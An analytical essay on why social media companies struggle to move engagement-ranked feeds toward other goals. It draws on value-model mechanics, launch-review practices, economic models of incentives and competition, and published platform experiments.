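# Why companies find it hard to change recommender systems built for engagement

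## How an engagement-ranked feed works and who can change it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of an online service sees, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube or the clips on TikTok. The large social media companies have built theirs around engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, comments, shares and return visits. Machine-learning models predict how a user will respond to an item, and the software puts the items with the highest predicted engagement at the top. Legislators, researchers and some of the companies' own employees have asked for feeds that serve other goals, such as users' long-term satisfaction and the safety of minors. Whether a company can produce such a feed depends partly on its software and partly on how it decides what to release.

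Engagement became the standard ingredient in feed ranking because companies can measure clicks and watch time for each post. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a company may care about advertising revenue, contented users or even civic goals, but has no good way to trace any of these back to the choice of one post for one person at one moment. Developers use engagement as a proxy for these goals and know its limits. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Feeds*, an expert report on recommender design, that on services funded by advertising, longer visits also bring more revenue and more data for targeting ads.

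### From a pool of posts to one screen

Moehring and colleagues divide the process of building a feed into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation picks plausible items from a pool that can contain billions, so it has to use very little computation per item. Ranking gives each candidate a score for this user in this context. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for secondary aims, such as avoiding several posts in a row from one source.

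In a description updated in May 2026, X (2026) says its "For You" feed selects posts in roughly the following steps. The software collects posts from accounts the user follows, and a model searches the rest of the network for posts similar to those the user has engaged with before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, uses the user's history to estimate the probability of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting the author or reporting the post. The software combines these estimates into one score, lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, and runs a last check for spam and violence. X writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, but the weights that combine the estimates remain. The description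 gives the signs of these weights (positive for a repost, negative for a block) but not their sizes.

Scoring can begin before the third stage. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Instagram uses formulas of the same kind to score candidates at retrieval, in an early ranking and in a late ranking that handles a few hundred posts per request. Anyone who wants a different feed may therefore have to change more than one formula, because the late ranking cannot promote a post that an earlier stage removed.

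### The value model

The formula that turns predictions into a score is the value model. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this post, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. (Some terms are predicted amounts, such as seconds of viewing, and Instagram's deployed version also multiplies some groups of terms together.)

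In this example with invented numbers, post A is a quarrel about parking and post B is a friend's holiday photos. The value model has three terms, which weight a like at 1, a comment at 10, and hiding the post at −20.

| | Post A (quarrel) | Post B (photos) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a comment | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Probability of hiding the post | 0.004 | 0.001 |
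| Score when a comment weighs 10 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Score when a comment weighs 4 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

For post A, the first score is 1 × 0.06 + 10 × 0.05 − 20 × 0.004 = 0.48, and the quarrel ranks first. Cutting the comment weight from 10 to 4 puts the photos first. The two posts tie at a comment weight of about 7.1. The predictions are the same in both rows, so the change doesn't require retraining a model.

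People sometimes set these numbers by hand and sometimes leave the choice to software. *ReAlign* (2026), a paper on re-ranking, describes "manually specified" business importance weights. Instagram's engineers instead use Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that tries different weights on live users and looks for those that raise a few "north-star" metrics. People choose these metrics, which are the top-level numbers the company uses to judge the product. An engineer who lowers a weight by hand without changing the target metrics should expect the next round of tuning to raise it again if the old value served those metrics better.

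A weight also gives less precise control than the invented case suggests. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between Instagram's prediction that a viewer will like a post and that viewer's past rate of liking things, so much of the prediction reflects habit. For someone who likes nearly everything, the "like" term adds a lot to every candidate post's score, regardless of what the post itself contributes.

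YouTube takes a different approach, which Narayanan earlier described as ranking by expected watch time. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model on the video watch page that learns to predict a reward, a value calculated by a formula that combines engagement and other user signals. Engineers can build the formula from roughly a hundred signals and combinations of signals, including survey answers and measures of whether people come back. The trade-off between goals is in the training data, so changing it means retraining the model, which takes hours.

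### What a company can adjust

The levers differ a good deal in how much engineering they need.

- The target metric is the number that managers ask a product team to raise and judge it by. Changing it may need no code at all if the company already measures the new quantity, and it redirects everything tuned to the old one.
- Weights are settings in a configuration file where the value model is an explicit formula. Chen and colleagues write that even a new term on Instagram ships in hours and reverts as fast, provided it reuses existing predictions. Where the weights sit inside a reward, as at YouTube, the lever requires retraining.
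- Demotions lower the score of a class of posts without deleting them. They are a configuration change if a model already recognises the class, and a training project if none does.
- Survey-based predictions estimate what users would answer if asked about a post. They need a survey, a new model and a new term in the value model.
- Interface features determine which actions exist to predict. Facebook and Twitter originally had no button for resharing a post, and adding one let posts travel from network to network. This is redesign.
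- Defaults are the settings a user has unless someone changes them. Switching one is usually a small edit, and it can matter more than the feature behind it. When Instagram offered teenagers an optional tool against excessive use, about 0.2% of them took it up, according to testimony in The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*.

A change that is easy to make can still have effects that are hard to predict. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute includes a simulation of a demoted post spreading through a network. A 10% cut in each user's chance of noticing the post hardly changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach to a tenth. The model is deliberately simple and its exact numbers aren't meaningful, but such a threshold would make it hard to reduce a post's reach only slightly.

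Surveying users is the most direct way to replace behaviour with stated preference, and Meta (2026) describes adding a survey to Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. In a random share of viewing sessions, Meta asks users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Engineers trained a small model on the answers, using the main system's existing predictions as inputs, which helps because the answers are so sparse. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified as matching a user's interests, users said 48.3% did; the new model raised that to 63.2%. Meta then added the model's output to the value formula. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4% and total engagement rose 5.2%. This is decent evidence that the method works technically, but it doesn't show what Meta would do if using a survey signal reduced engagement.

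### From an idea to a release

Suppose an engineer in the invented example wants to cut the comment weight from 10 to 4, hoping to show fewer quarrels. Recent papers from several companies contain enough information to reconstruct the likely steps, though the details differ by company.

The engineer's own manager is the first person who can block a change. Product teams work towards numerical goals, and *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025), a proposal for monitoring platforms through the legal process, calls for outside access to those goals because companies judge the teams by them. Slots for experiments are scarce, so a team whose goal is more comments has little reason to use one on a change likely to reduce them.

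Many changes then go through an offline check on logged data. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes this process at DASHEN, a gaming-community app owned by the Chinese company NetEase. A candidate change there can improve the main score and still fail because it harms a protected metric. Engineers then decide which of the remaining candidates to test live. The offline check reveals little about a change to the weights. The effect of such a change depends on the other terms and on how people respond, and Chen and colleagues say replaying old logs cannot measure it.

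The live test is an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the changed feed and analysts compare them with the rest. They look at the target metric and at guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit. These tests can detect very small changes. In a set of Instagram experiments that gave each version 3% of traffic, the margin of error on sessions (separate visits to the app) was about 0.02%, so a loss of one visit in two thousand would show up. But a test can detect an effect such as reduced ill feeling among neighbours only if somebody has built a measure of it.

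The results go to launch review, the meeting or procedure that decides whether a change reaches everyone. At NetEase, the review weighs the offline evidence, live results, business guardrails and technical readiness, and people make the final decision. A breach of a protected metric works as a veto, which gives whoever sets the guardrail limits considerable power over proposals they may never see. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares rules at Netflix, one of which launches the version with the highest statistically significant gain in a chosen proxy metric. Under that rule, the comment change would fail if it left the proxy flat. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes that central boards set the tolerated loss and the threshold for blocking a launch, and that a launch with noisy test results be blocked automatically until the team collects more data. This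 is a sensible protection against accidental damage, but it also puts the burden of proof on anyone whose change has an uncertain effect on the metrics.

Reviewers sometimes approve a change that lowers an engagement metric. Instagram added a term to its ranking that predicts whether a viewer will ask to see more posts like a recommended one. The change raised the platform's measure of interest in posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.63% and reduced time spent in the feed by 0.118%. The loss was small, and the team could point to a gain on its own metric. A published list of successful launches also doesn't show how many proposals with larger losses never launched.

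After release, a company can check a change's long-run effect with a holdout, a group of users it keeps on the old version for months or years. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdouts for at least 12 months. A short test can lead a company to launch a change for an effect that does not last, and it may miss harms that build up slowly. Instagram, for example, launched one ranking term because it increased sessions by 0.066%. After eight weeks of retuning the rest of the formula, that gain had disappeared, though the term still increased time spent in the feed.

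Much of this route is now automated. At Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, *AgentX* (2026) reports that AI agents turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes in three weeks. YouTube's agents write the changes, train the models and run the live tests, while human engineers supply the initial idea and review the results. The agents run about a hundred experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers. This weakens the argument that trying alternatives takes too much labour. It may also weaken some claims that two goals conflict. Wang and colleagues report that engineers tried for several months to find reward settings that would improve metrics both for YouTube as a whole and for one part of it, but failed, and that the agent found such settings in two weeks. But the agents search for what their instructions specify, and at YouTube those instructions list the online metrics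 in order of importance.

### Two forms of steerability

Steerability is how reliably someone who wants a different outcome from the system can bring it about. It is close to alignment, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines in terms of whether an AI system enacts the intentions of its designers and users. For a system that a company owns and runs, steerability depends on both whether a setting has the desired effect (technical steerability) and whether the company will choose that setting (organisational steerability).

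Instagram's tool for taking breaks is a fairly clean organisational case. Volichenko, who worked on the app's mental well-being team, testified that the team wanted the tool switched on automatically for younger teenagers and did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, as Fortune (2026) reports. Nothing in that account suggests that the switch was hard to build. (Whether it would have improved anyone's well-being is a separate, technical question.)

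The comment weight is harder to classify. The company can lower it so that fewer posts that attract comments reach the top. But people also comment on things they like, so the change would demote requests for advice and birth announcements too. To demote only quarrels, the company needs a way to predict which posts will lead to them, and it needs a way to measure whether users are better off as a result. Stray and colleagues include optimising for long-term outcomes and establishing what effects recommenders have among the field's open problems. These are real technical limits, but some also result from earlier choices, such as never surveying users about an outcome that the company now has no way to rank for.

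In AI governance, which remedy can work depends on whether a system's owner is unable or unwilling to redirect it. If nobody can reliably redirect the system, ordering the owner to do so achieves little, and a regulator would do better to fund measurement research, restrict where the system operates or require a simpler substitute. Some laws already require feeds that don't use predictions about the individual user. If the owner can redirect the system but declines, more research will not help much, and the useful tools are liability, audits and disclosure of the metrics behind the decision, which attach consequences to declining. Moehring and colleagues criticise many attempts at regulation for ignoring the incentives inside companies, and want platforms to publish both their value-model weights and the metrics they use to evaluate product teams. Their proposal for minors covers both possibilities.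 Platforms would have to optimise minors' feeds for long-term value by default, and a platform that knows too little about long-term value to do that would have to use a non-personalised feed.

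## What economic theory predicts about metrics and competition

Companies that set target metrics for product teams face a problem that economists studied long before social media existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued that when a job combines several tasks, as most do, a reward for one task draws effort away from the others. They used this to explain why so many employees get a fixed salary even when their employer could measure and pay for some of their output. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

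### Rewarding a team for time spent

In the model, an employer hires an agent who divides effort between a task the employer can measure (t₁) and one it cannot (t₂). The agent's cost, C, depends on both efforts, and the employer receives a benefit, B. The employer sees only a noisy measure of t₁ and pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit of that measure. The agent works on the measured task until one more unit of effort costs α. The unmeasured task earns nothing, so the agent does only as much of it as he or she is willing to do unpaid.

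If the measurement noise is negligible, the best reward for the employer to offer is:

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which work on one task makes further work on the other harder, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it. When both tasks draw on the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, which lowers the best reward.

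Now take an invented product team whose target metric is time spent. Its measured task is to increase that number, and its unmeasured task is to make the time worthwhile for users. A unit of the measured work is worth 1 to the company in the long run, and a unit of the unmeasured work is worth 3. (The team's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂). The last term means that engineers like doing some work for its own sake.)

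| Reward per unit of time spent (α) | Effort on time spent | Effort on making it worthwhile | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The strongest reward triples the measured effort but cuts the value to the company by a quarter. The formula gives a best reward of 1 − 3 × ½ = −0.5, so in principle the company should slightly penalise time spent. But a team could then earn more by making the app worse, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the best reward in such cases can be zero. If the unmeasured work were worth 1 instead of 3, the best reward would be +0.5, and it would make sense to pay for time spent. The case against rewarding a metric therefore depends on how much the unmeasured work is worth and how strongly the two tasks compete.

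Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage beats any reward for the measured task if all tasks draw on the same stock of attention and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. This is because even a small reward pulls all of the agent's attention to the measured task. The result assumes that people do a reasonable amount of work without incentive pay and divide it as their manager asks, which seems plausible for salaried engineers.

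The model also suggests some remedies. An employer can restrict what the agent may do instead of paying for results, and guardrail metrics work roughly this way. An employer can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Social media companies do something similar when they set up growth teams, responsible for the number of users and how often they return, and integrity teams, responsible for reducing harmful content. But both teams' work affects the same ranking formula, so the tasks remain linked even when the jobs are separate. For example, a growth team that raises the weight on comments can undo an integrity team's demotion of quarrels.

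Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement*, an essay from a professional body for people who work on platform safety, reports that individual teams often have short-run engagement targets while leadership cares most about long-run retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. The multitask model assumes this kind of gap between what is rewarded and what the employer values. Because of the gap, misdirected effort hurts the company itself, which gives its leaders a reason to fix the targets. The model is much less useful for explaining harms that never reach the company's accounts, because B contains only what the employer values.

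This kind of failure is better known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, he observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe one way this happens, through the choices of staff. In a feed, it can also happen even when staff neglect nothing, because the software searches an enormous pool of content for whatever scores highest, and users and creators both affect the score.

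### Why engagement can misread users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start from a company that wants its users to be happy but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have wanted more or hoped somebody would take the bowl away.

Each user in the model has two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive: if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. "System 2" thinks ahead, and it also decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities describe a session:

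- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks system 1.

At first the user wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. Then the user has had enough but keeps scrolling while system 1 stays hooked, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the phases gives:

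session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 never opens the app.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The user views 5 items and gains 5. Engineers then find a change that lengthens the average session to 9 items. If the change does this by raising the span, q, to about 0.89, the user's gain rises to 9. If it instead raises moreishness, p, to 0.8, the gain falls to 1. An A/B test that records only session length gives the same result in both cases. If later changes push moreishness past about 0.83, the user quits, even though each earlier test looked like an improvement.

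Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. This weakens a common defence of engagement ranking, that people who disliked the result would leave. In the model people stay as long as they expect to gain anything at all, so high retention is compatible with almost no benefit. (Real users differ from one another. Some would reach their limit sooner, and their departure would give the company some warning.)

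However, maximising engagement comes close to maximising users' welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. A bit of moreishness can even accompany higher welfare, if the items that hook people are also ones they value more. Even without impulsive use, engagement can mislead when content holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. Which case applies depends on the platform's pool of content and can't be identified from session lengths alone.

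Surveys might help a company distinguish how valuable its content is from how moreish it is. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both very valuable and very moreish. The company could also ask users how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with its logs. Meta's Reels survey can't replace these questions, because a very moreish video can still match someone's interests.

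### How weights change what creators make

The people who make posts also respond to ranking. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) models two producers competing for one user's attention when posts are ranked by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours, such as clicks and likes. Behaviours differ in how well they indicate what the user values on reflection, how noisy the company's predictions of them are, and how hard they are for producers to manipulate. The best weight for the user is proportional to how well the behaviour indicates value, divided by the variance of the prediction. A behaviour that is twice as good an indicator as another but has four times the prediction variance should therefore get half the weight. This complicates replacing clicks with rarer, more deliberate signals, because companies have less data on those signals and their predictions are likely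 to be noisier.

Milli and colleagues tested their rule on data about some 70 million links shared on Facebook, comparing it with the company's reported weights from 2017, when each emoji reaction counted as much as five likes. Links selected with the new weights had more value to users, less misinformation and better-quality sources. The gain in user value is weak evidence, because they defined value by correlation with the "love" reaction and never showed anyone the re-ranked links. The drop in misinformation is more interesting because the formula wasn't designed to reduce it.

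In their model manipulation doesn't hurt users at all. Both producers put the same effort into it, the efforts cancel out, and the ranking ends up as it would have been. But this follows from an assumption that producers' tricks leave the value of the item itself unchanged. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, drop that assumption and reach a much bleaker result. Each creator in their model chooses an amount of quality and an amount of "gaming", such as clickbait or provocation. In the simplest version:

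user's benefit = quality − gaming/t + a

engagement = quality + gaming

creator's cost = quality + g × gaming, with g at least 0 and below 1

Here t is the user's tolerance for gaming and a is what the user gets from a post that took no effort. Raising engagement through gaming takes creators less effort than raising it through quality. Creators choose what to make, and the platform then recommends the highest-scoring post among those that make the user no worse off than leaving would. The creator of the recommended post earns 1.

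If users are identical, a = 1, and gaming takes no effort, a creator under engagement ranking can always beat a rival by adding slightly more gaming. This continues until users are indifferent between the winning post and closing the app, which leaves them with a benefit of 0. If the platform instead picks posts at random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so everyone posts effortless material and users get a benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random recommendation whenever users are alike and a is positive.

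The theorem has a narrow scope. If effortless posts have no value to users, both methods leave users with zero benefit. When users differ in their tolerance, either method can leave them better off, and the paper constructs examples of both. Random selection also does better in the model than it would in practice, because the platform first removes every post that would leave the user worse off, which no company can do reliably. I read the theorem as a proof that ranking can waste all of the benefit, but it provides little information about how often this happens.

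The model also predicts that when users fall into many groups with very different tolerances, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. Creators who target one small group can win few viewers, so under engagement ranking they invest little in quality. A company in this position would have a selfish reason to change its formula if it could measure quality. If users are identical, however, ranking by engagement always produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. The model also predicts that if users are alike, the average quality of what they consume falls as gaming the formula takes more effort, because creators spend effort on gaming that could have gone into quality. Since secrecy makes gaming harder, Immorlica and colleagues take this as an argument for publishing ranking formulas, which X does only in part.

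They test their prediction that gaming and quality go together using tweets that 1,730 Twitter users rated in a survey, with anger as the measure of gaming and likes as the measure of quality. Angrier tweets have slightly more likes (a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed), which they count as support. But likes are themselves engagement, so the finding could simply mean that anger attracts likes.

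An ordinary A/B test would miss most of these effects. If a company changes the feed for 3% of users, creators have almost no reason to change what they make, so the test measures how users respond to the kinds of posts creators were already making. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) illustrates the possible error with simulations that vary regularisation, a setting that limits how closely a model follows its training data. In a simulated market built around trends, the best setting for users was 10 or higher when content stayed fixed, and 1 or lower when creators competed. In a market of niches, the two best settings barely differed.

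A company that could perfectly predict creators' behaviour would still have different interests from its users. Chen, Li and Preuss (2025), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, work out what a platform would do to maximise advertising revenue. It would filter out the weakest creators, show middling ones only to people interested in their subject, and spread the strongest creators' viral posts to people for whom they are less relevant. Showing people these less relevant posts is part of how the platform maximises revenue, so better engineering would not stop it.

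### Two platforms that would both prefer restraint

A company might also want to change its feed but hold back because it fears its rivals. Suppose two platforms share an audience, and each can either show restraint, by ranking its feed partly for long-term satisfaction, or maximize engagement. If both show restraint, each earns 10. A platform that maximizes engagement loses 3 in the long run through burnt-out users, nervous advertisers and lawsuits, but it takes 6 from a rival that shows restraint. These numbers are invented, and the table is calculated from them.

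| | B shows restraint | B pushes engagement |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 13 |
| A pushes engagement | A earns 13, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

A earns 3 more by pushing, whether B holds back (13 instead of 10) or pushes too (7 instead of 4). The same is true for B, so both push and earn 7, although each would earn 10 if neither pushed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is the cost of pushing and k is the business it takes from a restrained rival, the dilemma arises when c is above zero and k is larger than c.

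I think the argument depends on the condition on c. If pushing engagement raised a company's profit even without a rival, c would be negative. Both companies would then do best when both push, and an executive who blamed competition would be making an excuse. The Integrity Institute essay reports that in company experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds show substantially higher long-run retention than users with chronological ones. This suggests that some engagement ranking raises profit on its own. It doesn't show whether pushing engagement further also does, because the experiments compared engagement-ranked feeds with unranked ones, not with moderately restrained ones.

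Several things can remove the trap, including users who value restraint. If enough of them move to the calmer platform to bring k down from 6 to 2, a platform earns 10 with restraint and 9 without it when its rival is restrained, and 8 with restraint and 7 without it when its rival isn't. Low switching also reduces k, because there is little business to take if people rarely change apps or divide their time between them. Even if system 2 favors the calmer app when users choose what to open, k could stay high because, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 1 determines how long each session lasts.

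Long horizons can also help sustain restraint. Suppose the companies face this choice every quarter, and each shows restraint until the other defects, after which both push forever. Let d be the weight a company gives to next quarter's profit relative to this quarter's. Restraint is worth 10/(1 − d) in total, and defection is worth 13 now plus 7d/(1 − d) later. Restraint is at least as profitable as defection if d is at least 0.5. Investors who demand quick results would in effect lower d.

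That threshold assumes that each company detects the other's defection within a quarter. Ranking weights are mostly secret, so detection may take longer, and if it takes two quarters, the required d rises to about 0.71. More rivals also make the arrangement harder to sustain, since a single new entrant with no stake in it can break it. An explicit agreement could also violate antitrust law. An outside rule that binds both platforms avoids these problems, and so might a legal settlement whose terms apply only once rivals accept them too.

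### Traps among users

People can also trap one another, even on a single platform. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, define a product market trap by two conditions: a person chooses to use the product given that others use it, and the same person would be better off if nobody did. The usual way to value a free app is to ask how much money someone would need to give it up. That compares using the app with being the only one left out. If being left out is unpleasant, the answer overstates what the app adds to the person's life:

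value of using it while others do = value compared with a world without it − value of being a non-user while others use it

The researchers tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked how much users would need if other participating students at their university also received offers to deactivate. Last, they asked what each student would pay, or need to receive, for all participating students to deactivate. Students had a reason to answer honestly because a randomly drawn offer could turn their answers into real transactions.

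| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others also get offers to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit together | $24 | $6 |
| Share who place a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |

By the formula above, the average TikTok user puts the cost of being left out at roughly $79 for four weeks. A comparison group valued navigation apps positively even when asked about everyone giving them up, so the framing of the questions probably doesn't explain the result.

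The average valuations are less certain than the overall pattern. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and the final samples contained 371 and 235 users. Those who declined seem to like the product more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely gave more negative valuations, so doubt about the plan may have led the study to underestimate the trap. Students in their early twenties may also fear missing out more than older users do.

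Applied to the two-platform table, the experiment suggests that many users who would value restraint can't reward it on their own. A student who prefers a calmer app gains little by moving to it if her friends stay where they are. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that, in this kind of trap, a company can also raise demand by making it worse not to use its product. They mention that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without accounts. A monopolist would also have an incentive to do this.

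### Too little competition

Some critics of the large platforms blame a lack of competition instead. Because social media apps charge users no money, a company with market power can exploit it by showing more advertisements, collecting more data or letting the feed get worse, rather than by raising a price. Suppose a change annoys users but brings in 3 units of extra advertising revenue. If users can easily move to a similar app, enough of them leave that the company loses 5 units, so it drops the change. If all their friends are on this app, fewer leave, and the company loses only 1 unit and goes ahead. On this account, companies have plenty of room to improve their feeds but little competitive pressure to do so.

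The best-known attempt to act on concentration in this market was the US Federal Trade Commission's 2020 case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which ended in dismissal. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that having more separate platforms would by itself end the traps they describe, since each platform could create its own. But they also think that fear of missing out helps platforms grow large without providing much value. If so, breaking one up would destroy less value than standard theory implies. They say that judging a breakup would require knowing how the benefits to users compare with the harm to non-users, and which apps people treat as substitutes.

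When one feed becomes calmer than its rival, the race account predicts that people will drift to the more compelling feed, while the concentration account predicts that they would choose the better feed if they had a real alternative. Both could be true of the same company, because friends keep people on Instagram while its short videos compete with TikTok's for each minute of viewing.

The most informative test would be for a large platform to lower its engagement weights for everyone in a few countries while its rivals changed nothing. Records of phone use could show whether people spent more time on rival apps, and surveys could show whether those who stayed preferred the new feed. A large shift of time to more engaging apps would support the idea that companies are caught in a race for engagement. If little time moved and the company restored the old weights anyway, competition would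 be a poor explanation for its decision. An ordinary holdout experiment can't replace this test because it tracks only one app and leaves most of each user's friends on the other version.

The arrival of a strong rival is a cruder test. If competition pushes companies into a race for engagement, established platforms should respond by pushing engagement harder, and users' satisfaction should fall. If concentration was the problem, satisfaction should rise as companies start to compete on quality. Platforms will compete for users' time in either case, so neither engagement figures nor Instagram's launch of Reels in response to TikTok can show which explanation is right. A researcher would need satisfaction surveys from before and after the rival appeared.

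Companies' attitudes to regulation also offer some evidence. A company caught in the trap should welcome a rule that binds its rivals too, because its profit in the example would rise from 7 to 10, while a company that profits from captive users should oppose the rule. But a large company might also support a costly rule because smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply, so public support for regulation would be weaker evidence than public opposition.

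## Experiments companies ran on their own users

Companies regularly measure how much engagement they lose when they rank content for something else. Most of the publicly known losses are below 1%, and some turned into gains within months. Engagement falls much more when companies remove engagement predictions from the feed altogether.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected much of this evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They held a day-long workshop for 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, then compared what the participants agreed on with published papers and leaked documents. Some claims come only from unnamed platforms, so outsiders can't check them.

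### Feeds without engagement ranking

In 2018 Facebook gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order. After ten days they were spending 3% less time on Facebook, and their time was still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues about similar experiments, in which the losses lasted for months or years. These comparisons measure more than the effect of engagement ranking, because the normal feeds also use many other signals and the chronological ones usually keep some quality filters.

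Revenue can rise when engagement falls. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes a leaked report on a February 2018 test, possibly the same one, in which a researcher almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users. Engagement dropped and these users hid 50% more posts, but Facebook made more money from them as they scrolled. The company kept its ranking anyway, which suggests that it did not base that decision on immediate advertising revenue.

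### How Google measured learned blindness to ads

The most careful published work on long-run effects is about a simpler trade-off, how many ads to show on Google's search pages. More ads bring more clicks at first, but people who see many poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the researchers separated this learning from the immediate effect.

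The researchers began with an ordinary A/B test of the existing version, A, against a new version, B. It ran for about three months and treated each browser cookie as a user. The difference in clicks between the groups combined the immediate effect of B's different number of ads with the effect of people growing used to B. The second effect was usually much smaller, and seasonal swings in the immediate effect could hide it.

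The researchers first solved this by giving both groups the same version after the test ended. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned. But this gave no results until the treatment ended months later, so they added a second group that also got B, with new members each day who almost always saw A on other days. On any given day both groups saw B, but only one had a long history with it. Suppose the long-exposed group clicks on 2.7% of ads and the fresh group on 3.0% (invented numbers). The ads policy is the same for both, so the 10% relative drop measures the blindness.

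*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports on ten changes to the number and ranking of Google's ads. After each change, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, following an exponential curve with roughly the same learning rate. The paper attributes this to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on mobile search by about 50% over two years, which the paper describes as good for the business, without giving a revenue figure.

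This is good evidence that a company can measure a slow effect and act on it, but weaker evidence about feeds, because Google could put a price on ad blindness by counting lost clicks. A harm that leaves users' behaviour unchanged would not appear in either comparison. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) studied a similar problem at LinkedIn in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, and write that revenue and engagement often conflict.

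### Losses that reversed

Facebook spent a year testing the effect of sending some users far fewer notifications. App use fell at first, and a decision based on the first weeks would have favored keeping the notifications. But use recovered over the year, and the company eventually reported gains in both use and satisfaction.

Instagram has since automated part of this choice. Meta (2022) describes an experiment that randomly dropped half of the eligible notifications in a daily digest about stories. Engineers used the results to train a model that predicts how much difference a notification makes to each user, so that the app can drop those with little effect. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that penalises repetitive notifications. It reports a significantly lower daily volume and a higher click-through rate. But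 the click-through rate is weak evidence of a benefit, because removing notifications that people ignore raises it even if total visits fall.

The results are clearer for demotions of low-quality posts. When YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues note that YouTube was still using a label for sensationalist tabloid content in 2021.

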